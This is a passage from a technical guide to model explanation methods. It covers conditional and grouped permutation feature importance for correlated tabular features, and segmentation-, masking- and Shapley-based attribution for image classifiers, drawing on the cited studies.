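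Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, extend shuffling within strata to any model. They train a separate decision tree to predict the feature of interest from the other features, then shuffle that feature's values within each leaf. The tree's splits define the strata, so an analyst can see what each stratum contains and examine the feature's importance there. If the feature varies smoothly with the others, though, some correlation remains inside every leaf.

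### Shuffling residuals

Another way to redraw a feature is to predict it from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. Suppose a model that predicts weight from height gives 85 kg for a person who weighs 90 kg, and 55 kg for a shorter person who weighs 52 kg. The errors are +5 and −3 kg. Swapping them produces weights of 82 and 60 kg, which are plausible for both people. Swapping the weights themselves would give the taller person a weight of 52 kg.

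This works if the residuals have the same distribution whatever values the other features take. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that this assumption holds for jointly Gaussian features but is restrictive in general. For example, it fails when pregnancy is predicted from sex. The predicted value is 0.2 for women and 0 for men, so a pregnant woman has a residual of +0.8. Adding that residual to a man's predicted value gives him a pregnancy value of 0.8, which is impossible.

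Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, use a random forest to predict each feature from the others, shuffle the residuals, and test whether the feature's score is above zero. They simulated 300 rows with 100 features in ten correlated blocks, and explained a neural network's predictions. As the correlation rose to 0.8, tests based on free shuffling flagged useless features more often than the intended 5%, while tests based on shuffled residuals stayed at 5%. The two methods ranked the features almost equally well, so the repair mattered mostly for deciding which features have any importance at all. Chamma and colleagues also show for linear models that, with a fixed training set, the score of a useless but correlated feature under free shuffling generally stays away from zero as the test set grows, so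 more test data would not have solved the problem.

### Knockoffs, and a comparison

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature, made without looking at the labels, that can replace the feature without changing the joint distribution of the features. The analyst replaces the feature with its knockoff and records how much the loss rises. This takes little computation once there is a generator, but the generator has to model how all the features depend on one another. Common software matches only their means and covariances, which is enough for Gaussian data. Chamma and colleagues warn that even slightly wrong knockoffs can cause large errors.

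Molnar and colleagues compared these repairs on simulated data for which they could compute the correct conditional score of x_1. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates with 3,000 rows and ten features when the model being explained is the true formula.

| How x_1 depends on the other features | Free shuffling | Strata | Residuals | Knockoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
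| Linearly on one | 37.4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Linearly on nine | 1,548 | 901 | 141 | 811 |
| In jumps, with a changing spread | 1,156 | 1.0 | 145 | 627 |

No method did best in every scenario. Strata did best when x_1 jumped as another feature crossed zero, but that scenario suited them because they are built with decision trees, which can represent such a jump. The residuals did far better when the dependence was a sum of nine features, which trees need many splits to approximate. With 90 features instead of ten, knockoffs were the most accurate in that scenario. An analyst should therefore plot how the features depend on one another before choosing a repair.

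### The Gaussian transform and the Boston houses

Residual shuffling can also push values out of range. If a feature lies between 0 and 1, a prediction of 0.97 plus a residual of 0.1 gives 1.07. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by shuffling on a different scale:

1. Convert every feature to normal scores, by replacing each value with the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
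2. Predict the scores of the feature of interest from those of the other features, using a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to percentiles, and those to values of the original feature.

Suppose x_1 and x_2 are both at their 90th percentile, so each has a normal score of 1.28. With a correlation of 0.9, the predicted score for x_1 is 1.15. If the row receives a residual of −0.50, the new score is 0.65, which is the 74th percentile. The row gets the value of x_1 at that percentile, which is always within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features. In the ten-feature simulation, which meets this condition, the method brought the scores for the linear model and the neural network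 close to the correct 0.034. The forest's scores varied more.

Another test used the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features for predicting house prices. One model was a linear regression with interactions (products of pairs of features). With free shuffling, its most important feature was ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. With the Gaussian transform, ZN's score fell to 0.72 and the crime rate's score fell from about 95 to 0.65, while the property tax rate and access to highways ranked highest. Knockoffs with the same transform reduced ZN's score only to 54.

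Part of this drop occurs because a conditional score measures a different quantity, which leaves out whatever ZN shares with other features. But the variance of the prices is only 84, so guessing the average price for every house would give a smaller error than 220. The regression must have made predictions far from the actual prices for the shuffled rows. When Borgonovo and colleagues applied SHAP, another attribution method that combines feature values from different rows, the regression predicted a price of about −1,000 for a house worth 8.8.

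A model's type alone is a poor guide to whether its scores are reliable. The random forest had the most inflated scores in the simulation, but was little affected on the Boston data. A forest averages training outcomes, so it can't predict a price outside the range of the training data, which limits the damage from impossible rows. A regression that includes products of features has no such limit. The regression in the simulation had no products and the true formula was linear, so its predictions were right even where it had no data. On the Boston data, the neural network fell between the forest and the regression. Its top features stayed the same, but free shuffling gave highway access about four times the score that the Gaussian transform did.

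### Refitting the model

LOCO, which refits the model without the feature, also avoids extrapolation, because neither model has to make predictions for impossible rows. Hooker and colleagues prove that for squared error and ideal models, refitting and conditional redrawing measure the same thing, apart from a factor of 2 that depends on the definition. In the ten-feature simulation, dropping x_1 would raise the squared error by 0.017.

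Refitting requires one training run per feature. Molnar and colleagues also object that it measures something different, since it involves a model other than the one that needs explaining. This is a reason to avoid refitting in an audit, but it is the natural method for deciding whether to keep collecting a measurement.

A variant shuffles the column and trains a new model on the altered table, so both models have the same number of features. Hooker and colleagues applied this to hourly bike rentals. Temperature ranked high under a random forest's ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining, presumably because other columns, such as the season, contain much of the same information. Someone who selected features by the ordinary scores might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

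However, retraining does not make significance tests reliable. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added noise features that were correlated with real ones but contributed nothing further to the prediction. These features often came out as significant in tests that compared the original model with one retrained on shuffled noise features. With many noise features, this happened far more than 5% of the time. The rate was about 5% when the replacement values came from the correct conditional distribution. They therefore recommend both redrawing conditionally and retraining, if the analyst has the resources.

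### Shuffling correlated features as a group

A weakness of both conditional scores and refitting is that features with overlapping information can all score near zero. In the telescope data, density is computed from brightness, width and length, so any one of the four can be calculated exactly from the other three. If the table contains all four, each has a conditional score of zero, however much the model relies on them.

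Shuffling correlated features as a group keeps their combinations intact. For x_1 and x_2 in the ten-feature simulation, the group score is 2 · Var(x_1 + x_2), or about 0.63, while the two free scores add up to 0.33 and the two conditional scores to 0.07. Hooker and colleagues point out that the group score cannot be calculated from the separate scores. The group score is also the same for models that agree on all real rows, as in the table of identical features, provided the group is independent of the remaining features. If it isn't, the shuffle creates impossible rows again.

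The analyst has to choose the groups, and the score doesn't divide the credit among the features in a group. This matters little when the features nearly duplicate one another, because the data contain little information about how to divide the credit.

### A test for unreliable scores

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose checking whether free shuffling causes extrapolation before paying for a repair. Their test works for random forests:

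1. Add a column of random numbers to the table and train the forest. This baseline feature is independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle one real feature. For every row, compute the average distance to the training rows that share its leaves. A large distance means that the forest is using dissimilar rows to make its prediction.
3. Do the same for the baseline feature, and average the differences between the two distances over all rows.
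4. Swap the labels "real" and "baseline" at random within each row's pair of distances, many times, to see how large an average difference chance alone produces. This gives a p-value.

With 500 rows and two features correlated at 0.75, the test's p-values for those two were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also detected a pair of strongly dependent features that lay on a circle, which a correlation matrix would have missed because their correlation is zero. In a dataset with two blocks of three correlated features, free shuffling ranked the two independent features last, whereas conditional importance ranked them first.

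A low p-value shows that the forest extrapolates, but not how far off the score is. Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the correct answer, so the "inflation" they report also includes the information that features share. The test becomes unreliable with many features, because all distances become similar in high dimensions. They suggest first combining the features into a few components. They reduced 630 genes to seven components this way, but with only 34 test rows the results were not clear-cut.

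### The case for free shuffling

Hooker and colleagues exempt the audit of a fixed model from their criticism. The forest with the irrelevant x_2 shows why. The score of x_2 is wrong about the data, since y depends only on x_1, but it correctly shows that the forest uses x_2. Some of the trees split on x_2, so recording it incorrectly will change the forest's prediction.

A lender's model might use an applicant's sex, in a table that also contains the form of address (Mr or Ms). Each column almost determines the other, so both have conditional scores near zero, and an auditor who computed only those scores might conclude that the model doesn't use sex. Shuffling the sex column freely would reveal that it does. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the mean squared change in the prediction under free shuffling is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. The rise in loss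 can be zero even when the model does depend on it, because better predictions on some rows can cancel out worse predictions on others. To check whether a model uses a feature, an auditor should therefore record the change in the prediction, which also doesn't require labels.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* compares feature rankings based on two kinds of Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. One kind ignores correlations between features, and the other respects them. In the first experiment, loan applicants could set up to ten features to their average values, in order of importance. Their predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking that ignored correlations. However, the test favours that ranking because it also changes features without regard to their correlates. In the second experiment, 40 out of 1,000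 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the ranking that respected correlations identified more of those genes.

A free-shuffling score of zero is therefore good evidence that a model ignores a feature, but a high score may come from behaviour that never occurs in practice, as with the model x_1 − x_2. According to SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Conditional Feature Importance (CFI)*, a conditional score above zero shows that the model uses the feature and that the feature adds information the others lack, but a score of zero can mean either that the model ignores the feature or that other features make it redundant.

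Sometimes neither score fits the question. Debeer and Strobl imagine a company choosing between two new screening tests for a disease. If the company can use only one test, it should compare how well each one alone predicts the disease. If it already uses an established test, it should compare what each new test adds to it.

| Question | Variant | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this model use the feature at all? | Free shuffling, recording the change in predictions | Includes behaviour on impossible rows |
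| Does the feature give this model information that the others lack? | Conditional redraw: strata, residuals or knockoffs | Near-duplicates all score close to zero |
| How much accuracy would be lost without the feature? | Drop the feature and refit | One training run per feature |
| How much does this model rely on a set of related features? | Shuffle the set as a group | No division of credit within the set |
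| How well does the feature predict the outcome alone? | Train a model on that feature only | Misses features that matter only in combination |

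## Dividing an image into regions and blanking them out

A table's columns are ready-made features, but an image has none, so an analyst has to create them. Single pixels work badly because each has little effect and the same position can show different things in different photographs. Neighbouring pixels are also nearly redundant, so blanking out one removes almost no information.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, show how redundant pixels are. They trained classifiers on images from which an evenly spaced pattern had removed most of the pixels. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, removing 70% of the pixels lowered the accuracy only from 94.45% to 93.89%. (These classifiers had seen the pattern in training. An ordinary classifier might do much worse.)

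Regions are less redundant than pixels, and there are far fewer of them. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 196 squares of 16 × 16, so blanking out each square in turn takes 196 runs of the model.

### Ways to form regions

A regular grid is the simplest way to divide an image. It is the same for every image, and its only setting is the size of the squares, but it cuts through objects.

Superpixels are regions that follow the edges in the image. An algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so a region might cover a bird's wing or a patch of sky. However, two objects of similar colour can end up in one superpixel, and a patterned object can be split into many.

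An analyst can also segment the image several times at different scales, so that an eye, a head and a whole dog are all candidate regions. XRAI, which adds up pixel gradients within regions, does this. Because the regions overlap, their scores no longer correspond to separate parts of the image.

Modern segmentation models such as Segment Anything (SAM) outline whole objects, but their outlines overlap and leave gaps. *Superpixel Anything* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2025) turns these outlines into a partition by subtracting smaller objects from the larger ones they overlap. If a person's outline includes a hat, the hat becomes one region and the rest of the person another. The method turns large leftover areas into background regions and assigns thin leftover strips, mostly along object boundaries, to nearby superpixels.

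Finally, an expert can draw the regions. For a chest X-ray, these could be the lungs, the heart and any chest tube. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic segmentation does worse than expert-assisted segmentation when features are noisy or partly covered. But an expert can only outline what they think might matter, and the model may rely on a shortcut elsewhere in the image.

### How SLIC works

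The most common superpixel algorithm is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). It is a version of k-means, the standard method for sorting points into k clusters around moving centres. Each pixel is a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position. The colours are in CIELAB, a colour space in which small distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, in *SLIC Superpixels*, describe the steps for an image with N pixels and K desired superpixels:

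1. Place K centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/K) pixels.
2. Move each centre to the spot in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that it doesn't start on an edge.
3. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre. Only centres whose surrounding square of 2S × 2S pixels contains the pixel are candidates, which keeps the algorithm fast.
4. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
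5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres settle, which takes 4 to 10 rounds.
6. Merge any disconnected fragments into the largest neighbouring superpixel.

The distance in step 3 is

D = d_colour + (m/S) · d_position

where m sets how compact the superpixels are. Achanta and colleagues use m = 10.

For example, 49 superpixels on an image of 224 × 224 pixels give S = 32. Suppose a pixel is 8 pixels from centre A, with a colour distance of 12, and 24 pixels from centre B, with a colour distance of 5. With m = 10, the combined distances are 14.5 for A and 12.5 for B, so the pixel joins B. With m = 20, they are 17 and 20, so it joins A. A high m therefore produces nearly a grid, while a low m produces irregular shapes that follow the colours. Some software squares the two terms, adds them and takes the square root, so the same m can produce different superpixels in different packages.

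SLIC dates from 2010 but is still recommended over newer algorithms, according to *Is an Image Also Worth 16x16=256 Superpixels?* (Avelar, Tavares and Lamb, 2026). Its main weakness is that it follows colour edges, which do not always match the edges of objects. Walther and colleagues follow objects more accurately by combining SAM's outlines with learned features.

### The number and placement of regions

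Dividing an image into only a few regions mixes relevant and irrelevant pixels in each one. Using more regions reduces this mixing, but each region then matters less on its own, and its score becomes harder to estimate.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured the second effect on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They used LIME, a method that blanks out random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Their regions were boxes around pieces of text, plus a grid over the rest of the page. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and compared how the runs ranked the regions. As the grid became finer, from 4 × 4 to 30 × 10, the average rank correlation between runs fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The correlation was 0.79 with SLIC and 0.43 with Quickshift, a superpixel algorithm that offers no direct control over the number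 of regions.

A plain 4 × 4 grid without text boxes had the highest correlation between runs, 0.98. This doesn't make it the best choice, because runs can agree even when the regions aren't useful. For example, with only a top half and a bottom half, the ranking would hardly ever change, but it would explain very little.

The way an image is divided can also hide a shortcut. Many of the scanned pages carry an identification code specific to their class, and earlier studies had shown that classifiers rely on these codes. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages. When the regions were only text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 pages. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small codes with the paper around them. The code ranked as low as 71st on one page, which must have had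 at least 71 regions, so more regions would not necessarily have helped.

The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 pages based on the text-box result and did not count pages where only SLIC found the code. Still, someone using SLIC to look for this shortcut would probably have missed it.

Large regions also tend to score higher than small ones simply because blanking them out removes more of the image. Dividing each score by the number of pixels in the region corrects for this, but it can exaggerate the importance of tiny regions, so an analyst should look at both the original and the adjusted scores.

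### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

Vandenhirtz and Vogt found that replacing SLIC with watershed made little difference to their model, P2P. One part of P2P selects superpixels, and a classifier then receives only those, with the rest of the image set to zero. Watershed treats edges in the image as ridges in a landscape and floods the landscape from a set of starting points. The number of superpixels stayed about the same. Localization in the table is the share of selected pixels that lie on the object.

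| Dataset | Measure | SLIC | Watershed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy | 94.42% | 93.95% |
| ImageNet-9 | Localization | 69.25% | 67.70% |
| COCO-10 | Accuracy | 89.53% | 90.05% |
| COCO-10 | Localization | 47.01% | 46.95% |

Over ten training runs on ImageNet-9, the SLIC version had a standard deviation of 0.30 points for accuracy and 1.06 for localization, so the gaps are small. On COCO-10, watershed was slightly more accurate. In preliminary experiments, SLIC's other settings also had little effect as long as there were more than 20 superpixels.

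These results are useful for building a model like P2P, but they are weak evidence about how to explain an ordinary classifier. P2P trains on masked images, so it can adapt to whichever superpixels it gets. An ordinary classifier is trained without masked images, and an analyst applies the regions only after training. The experiment also compared two algorithms that both follow edges, and did not test a grid or whole objects. Localization measures whether the selected pixels lie on the object, not whether an attribution correctly identifies what a model relied on.

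Studies of ordinary classifiers found larger effects. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) compared SLIC with a 7 × 7 grid on three convolutional networks and found that the segmentation mattered more than the scoring method. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) used LIME to explain a classifier that detects malaria in blood cells. On 85 images of infected cells, it measured the overlap between LIME's top region and an area that people had marked as relevant, using the Jaccard coefficient (the area the two share divided by the total area they cover).

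Quickshift scored 0.52 with LIME's default settings and 0.89 with tuned settings. The other algorithms, also tuned, scored between 0.86 and 0.98, so tuning Quickshift made a bigger difference than switching between tuned algorithms. But these scores measure agreement with people, which shows how plausible an explanation is, and Schallner and colleagues tuned the settings to maximise that agreement. If a classifier relied on a stain elsewhere in the image, an accurate explanation would score low.

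### What to put in place of a region

A neutral replacement value would remove the region's evidence and add none. No value is neutral for every image.

| Replacement value | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Black | Dark objects barely change; elsewhere it adds dark shapes with sharp edges |
| Grey, or the mean colour of the dataset | The same problem, with grey objects and grey shapes |
| The region's own mean colour | A superpixel has nearly uniform colour, so a red sign stays red |
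| Blur | Coarse shapes and colours remain visible |
| Random noise | Adds a texture that photographs don't have |
| Generated filling | The generator may redraw what the analyst wanted to remove |

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show how strongly the blanks themselves can influence a prediction. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel squares in a photograph of a flatworm. Depending on which squares were black, the convolutional network ResNet-50 predicted "jigsaw puzzle", "cliff dwelling" or "crossword puzzle", which a pattern of black squares resembles. Across 10,000 images, blacking out random squares shifted the predictions towards a few such classes, and once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to what was still visible. The network often changed its prediction even when the squares came from the least relevant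 parts of the image.

Other fillings did not solve the problem. The dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and random noise all gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the objects in fully blurred images. Very large squares also reduced the bias, perhaps because they produce less of a pattern.

The colour used to blank out regions affects the attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours and compared the top regions for each pair of colours. The top regions overlapped barely more than randomly chosen regions would. A user who saw only one of these maps could not have known that another colour would highlight other regions.

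An inpainting model avoids leaving an obvious blank by filling the gap with plausible content based on the rest of the image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) tested this on photographs of birds and found that inpainting removed more of the evidence for the bird than grey or blur did, and produced far more realistic images.

However, filling a region with generated content measures conditional importance, which is how much the region matters given the rest of the image. If the region covers one of a dog's eyes, the generator will probably paint another eye, and the score will be close to zero even if the model relies heavily on eyes. The method works best when the region covers the whole object, so that the surroundings do not reveal what was there. The score also depends on the generator, a second model with its own errors.

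### Why a transformer may cope better

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every position, so a removed region must be filled with replacement values. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the analyst can delete a region's tokens instead of filling the region in. The softmax then distributes the attention weights over the remaining tokens.

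When Jain and colleagues did this with the flatworm, the transformer kept its prediction or switched to "sea slug", a similar animal. They also removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still detected the same other objects. The transformer's predictions changed less than ResNet-50's. Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, because the transformer's predictions also changed less when its squares were black, though more than when it received no tokens for them.

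Deleting tokens isn't perfectly neutral either, because the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the outline of the deleted region. A bird-shaped outline, for example, can still suggest a bird. Regions also may not line up with the patches. Jain and colleagues deleted every patch that a region touched, which in that case removes more than the region itself.

Retraining a convolutional network with half of the squares blacked out at random greatly reduced the bias. But like refitting on tabular data, this produces a different model, so it doesn't suit an audit.

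When retraining is not an option, a simple control is to black out a background area of the same size and shape. Suppose blacking out a bird's head lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.90 to 0.40, giving the head a score of 0.50, while blacking out a matching piece of sky lowers it to 0.65. Up to half of the head's score could then come from the black shape rather than the missing head. The sky may itself be evidence for a bird, so it is best to average over several background areas.

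### What to report

Anyone who publishes a region-based attribution should state:

- **The segmentation method**, with its settings and software. For SLIC, these include m and the formula for the distance.
- **The number of regions** in the image, rather than only the number requested, and the range of their sizes.
- **The replacement value**, including the exact colour or the strength of the blur. "Mean colour" could refer to the region, the image or the dataset.
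- **Sensitivity to the segmentation.** Repeat the analysis with a grid and with about half and twice as many regions. Since the regions no longer match, compare the maps pixel by pixel.
- **Sensitivity to the replacement value.** Repeat the analysis with at least one very different filling and report how many of the top regions stay the same. If the top five regions under black and under blur have three in common, their Jaccard coefficient is 3/7, or 0.43.
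- **The effect of blanking out background areas** of similar size.

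## Scoring regions from many blanked-out copies

Occlusion, the simplest way to score image regions, blanks out one region at a time and records how far the label's probability falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph to check whether a classifier had located the object or was relying on the surroundings. With 64 regions, occlusion takes 65 model runs, including one on the original image.

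Blanking out one region at a time fails when one region can substitute for another. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each in its own region. The model gives "dog" a probability of 1 if at least one is visible, and 0 if both are blanked out. Blanking out either dog alone doesn't change the probability, so both regions score 0, even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

To detect this kind of dependence, an analyst has to blank out several regions at once. The methods below differ in which combinations they blank out and how they calculate scores from the results.

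### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which tries random combinations and summarises the results with a linear model:

1. Draw a random on/off pattern z over the regions, where z_i is 1 if region i stays visible and 0 if it is blank.
2. Grey out the "off" regions in a copy of the image and run the model on it.
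3. Give the copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times. The original software uses 50 regions and 1,000 copies by default.
5. Fit a linear model, g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + …, that minimises the weighted squared difference from the model's outputs.
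6. Use the coefficient w_i as the score of region i.

Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by selecting a few regions (ten in their photograph example) with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They then fit the linear model using only those regions.

For the two dogs, an unweighted fit over all four patterns scores each dog as the average output when it is visible minus the average when it is blank, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. LIME can therefore detect the dogs, which occlusion misses. However, the closeness weights pull the scores towards the zero that occlusion gives. If each blanked-out dog halves a copy's weight, the scores fall to 0.33, and if it cuts the weight to a tenth, they fall to 0.09. With a very small σ, LIME therefore misses the dogs too.

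The linear fit is also off by 0.25 for every pattern. For the original image, it predicts 1.25, because the intercept w_0 is 0.25. No linear model can represent "either dog is enough". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. A good fit still doesn't help if the regions are the wrong features. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a decision that no combination of visible and grey regions can explain.

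### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. Here the participants are regions, and v(S) is the model's output when only the regions in the set S are visible. With n regions in total, the score of region i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

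where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The formula is easier to understand as a procedure: start with a blank image, reveal the regions one at a time in random order, and record how much each one raises the output when it appears. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders.

It is the only way of assigning scores that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the output for the full image minus the output for the blank one.
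- **Symmetry:** two regions that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- **Null player:** a region that never makes a difference gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought several attribution methods into this framework under the name SHAP. The axioms determine unique scores only for a given v, and an analyst still has to choose the regions and the replacement value that define v.

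In the two-dog example, whichever dog appears first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each scores 0.5 on average. An unweighted linear fit gives the same result, but only because there are two regions. With three dogs, when any one is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the linear fit gives each 0.25, so its scores add up to only 0.75.

An exact calculation for 50 regions requires about 10^15 model runs, so analysts sample random orders instead. A hundred orders take about 4,900 runs and, in the two-dog example, give each score a standard error of 0.05. The sampled scores still add up exactly, because the contributions within each order do.

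KernelSHAP estimates the same values with a LIME-style regression. It gives the most weight to copies with nearly everything visible or nearly everything blank, and it forces the linear model to match the output for the full image and the blank one. Sarpong and Commey report that it can need fewer runs than sampling orders does.

### Splitting regions down a tree

Arranging the regions in a tree reduces the computation further. The Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value, uses only orders that keep each branch's regions together. In a binary tree, a region's score is the average, at each level, of the case where the neighbouring branch is fully visible and the case where it is fully blank.

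Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) show in *ShapBPT* that the number of evaluations for a balanced tree of depth d grows as 4^d, because the tree has 2^d regions at the bottom, each with 2^d combinations of visible and blank branches around it. For 64 regions, d is 6 and 4^d is 4,096, compared with 2^64 patterns for the exact Shapley value. Wider trees also reduce the number of evaluations. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives 4,096 evaluations for 50 features split into two groups, each with five subgroups of five. Counting every distinct pattern that the 50 scores require gives about 9,700, which is still manageable.

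However, the scores depend on the tree. Suppose the tree first separates dog A from dogs B and C. A then scores 0.5, while B and C score 0.25 each. The total is still 1, but A gets twice as much credit as B only because of its position in the tree.

Software can also build the tree as it runs, splitting the highest-scoring region until it reaches a fixed number of model runs. The standard SHAP software halves rectangles. ShapBPT instead follows a tree that it builds from the pixels upwards by repeatedly merging neighbouring areas with similar colours and compact shapes. Rashid and colleagues found that this tree outlined objects with fewer model runs. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) divides the image into quarters and subdivides only those that score above a threshold. All these shortcuts can miss a region whose parts have opposite effects, because its total score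 may be close to zero.

### RISE

*RISE* scores each pixel by the model's average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. With N masks M_k and a probability p that a pixel is visible, the estimate is

score of a pixel = (1/(N·p)) Σ_k f(copy k) · M_k(pixel)

RISE makes each mask by switching the cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, smoothly enlarging the grid to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. The masks have soft edges and don't require superpixels. Masking every pixel independently would produce noisy images and an enormous number of possible masks. In a photograph of several sheep, a classifier also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

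RISE scores have no natural zero. If each region is visible in half the copies, each of the two dogs scores 1, but a patch of grass that the model ignores scores 0.75, because at least one dog is visible in three quarters of the copies. Only differences between scores in the same map are therefore meaningful. Subtracting the average output when the region is blank gives 0.5 for each dog and 0 for the grass, the same as the unweighted linear fit.

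The formula also adds noise, because it divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel rather than the actual number. With 4,000 masks and p = 0.5, the actual number typically differs from 2,000 by 1 or 2%, which shifts the score by the same percentage. Dividing by the actual number removes this error.

### Searching for a small set of regions

Sometimes a user needs only a small set of regions that preserves the prediction. A greedy search starts with a blank image and tries revealing each region. It keeps the one that raises the output most, then repeats with the rest. *Less is More* (2024) introduced a version of this search for image attribution. According to *Less is More* (2025), ranking all N regions takes N²/2 + N/2 evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 regions.

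If adding a region never lowers the score and each region adds less as the set grows, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of that size. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) notes that neural networks may not meet these conditions. For example, a model may recognise a cyclist only when both the rider and the bicycle are visible. Each adds nothing on its own, so a greedy search would not favour either as its first choice.

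In the two-dog example, the search reveals one dog, reaches a probability of 1 and can stop. The result is correct but does not show that the other dog would also have been enough on its own.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, address the cyclist problem by giving the search a better starting set. They propose two ways to find one:

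- **CoPAIR** merges the 64 or so regions into about 16 larger groups, tests each group alone, and then tests pairs of the most promising groups.
- **TRACE** samples sets of exactly eight regions. In each of five rounds it tests 32 sets, keeps the best seven, and makes the regions in them more likely to appear in the next round. It returns the best set it has seen.

Greedy search then continues from the most useful part of the starting set. To evaluate an ordering, Gu and colleagues revealed the regions in that order and averaged the label's probability across the steps. On ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly, starting with TRACE raised this average from 0.843 to 0.868 for CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with captions. For the convolutional CLIP RN101, TRACE raised it from 0.668 to 0.685, and CoPAIR raised it further, to 0.704. For ResNet-101,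 TRACE raised the average only from 0.841 to 0.848, and CoPAIR lowered it slightly.

The total number of model runs fell by roughly a tenth on the two convolutional models. Combining CoPAIR with PhaseWin, a faster approximation of greedy search, reduced it more. On CLIP RN101, the combination matched ordinary greedy search (0.669 against 0.668) with 1,670 runs instead of 4,080. Random starting sets made greedy search worse in a test on 100 images, so the choice of starting set matters.

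Starting with TRACE gave worse results when the researchers blanked out regions in the same order. The label's probability should fall quickly in this test, but it fell more slowly, and its average rose from 0.046 to 0.072 on CLIP RN101 and from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101. This is probably because TRACE selects sets only by how well they preserve the prediction, and does not account for what the model can still do without them.

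Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct models' wrong answers to questions about images. Showing the model only ten selected regions corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. IGOS++, a gradient-based method, corrected 196 and 211, respectively. The corrections are impressive, but they are weaker as explanations because the questions ask only whether an object is present, and the search can try up to 160 sets of regions to find one that yields the right answer. Random sets of ten regions would be a useful comparison, since hiding most of a picture could by itself stop a model from reporting an object that isn't there.

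### Region sets with a statistical guarantee

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, take scores from any attribution method and choose a cutoff that should preserve the prediction for, say, 95% of new images. They use conformal prediction, a technique that sets error rates with the help of held-out examples:

1. For each image in a calibration set, find the highest cutoff at which the regions that pass it are enough for the model to predict the same class.
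2. Choose a common cutoff that is no higher than about 95% of these values.
3. For a new image, keep the regions that pass the common cutoff and set the rest to a fixed replacement value.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the common cutoff is too high for it at most about 5% of the time. This guarantee is an average over images, so it doesn't hold for each image separately.

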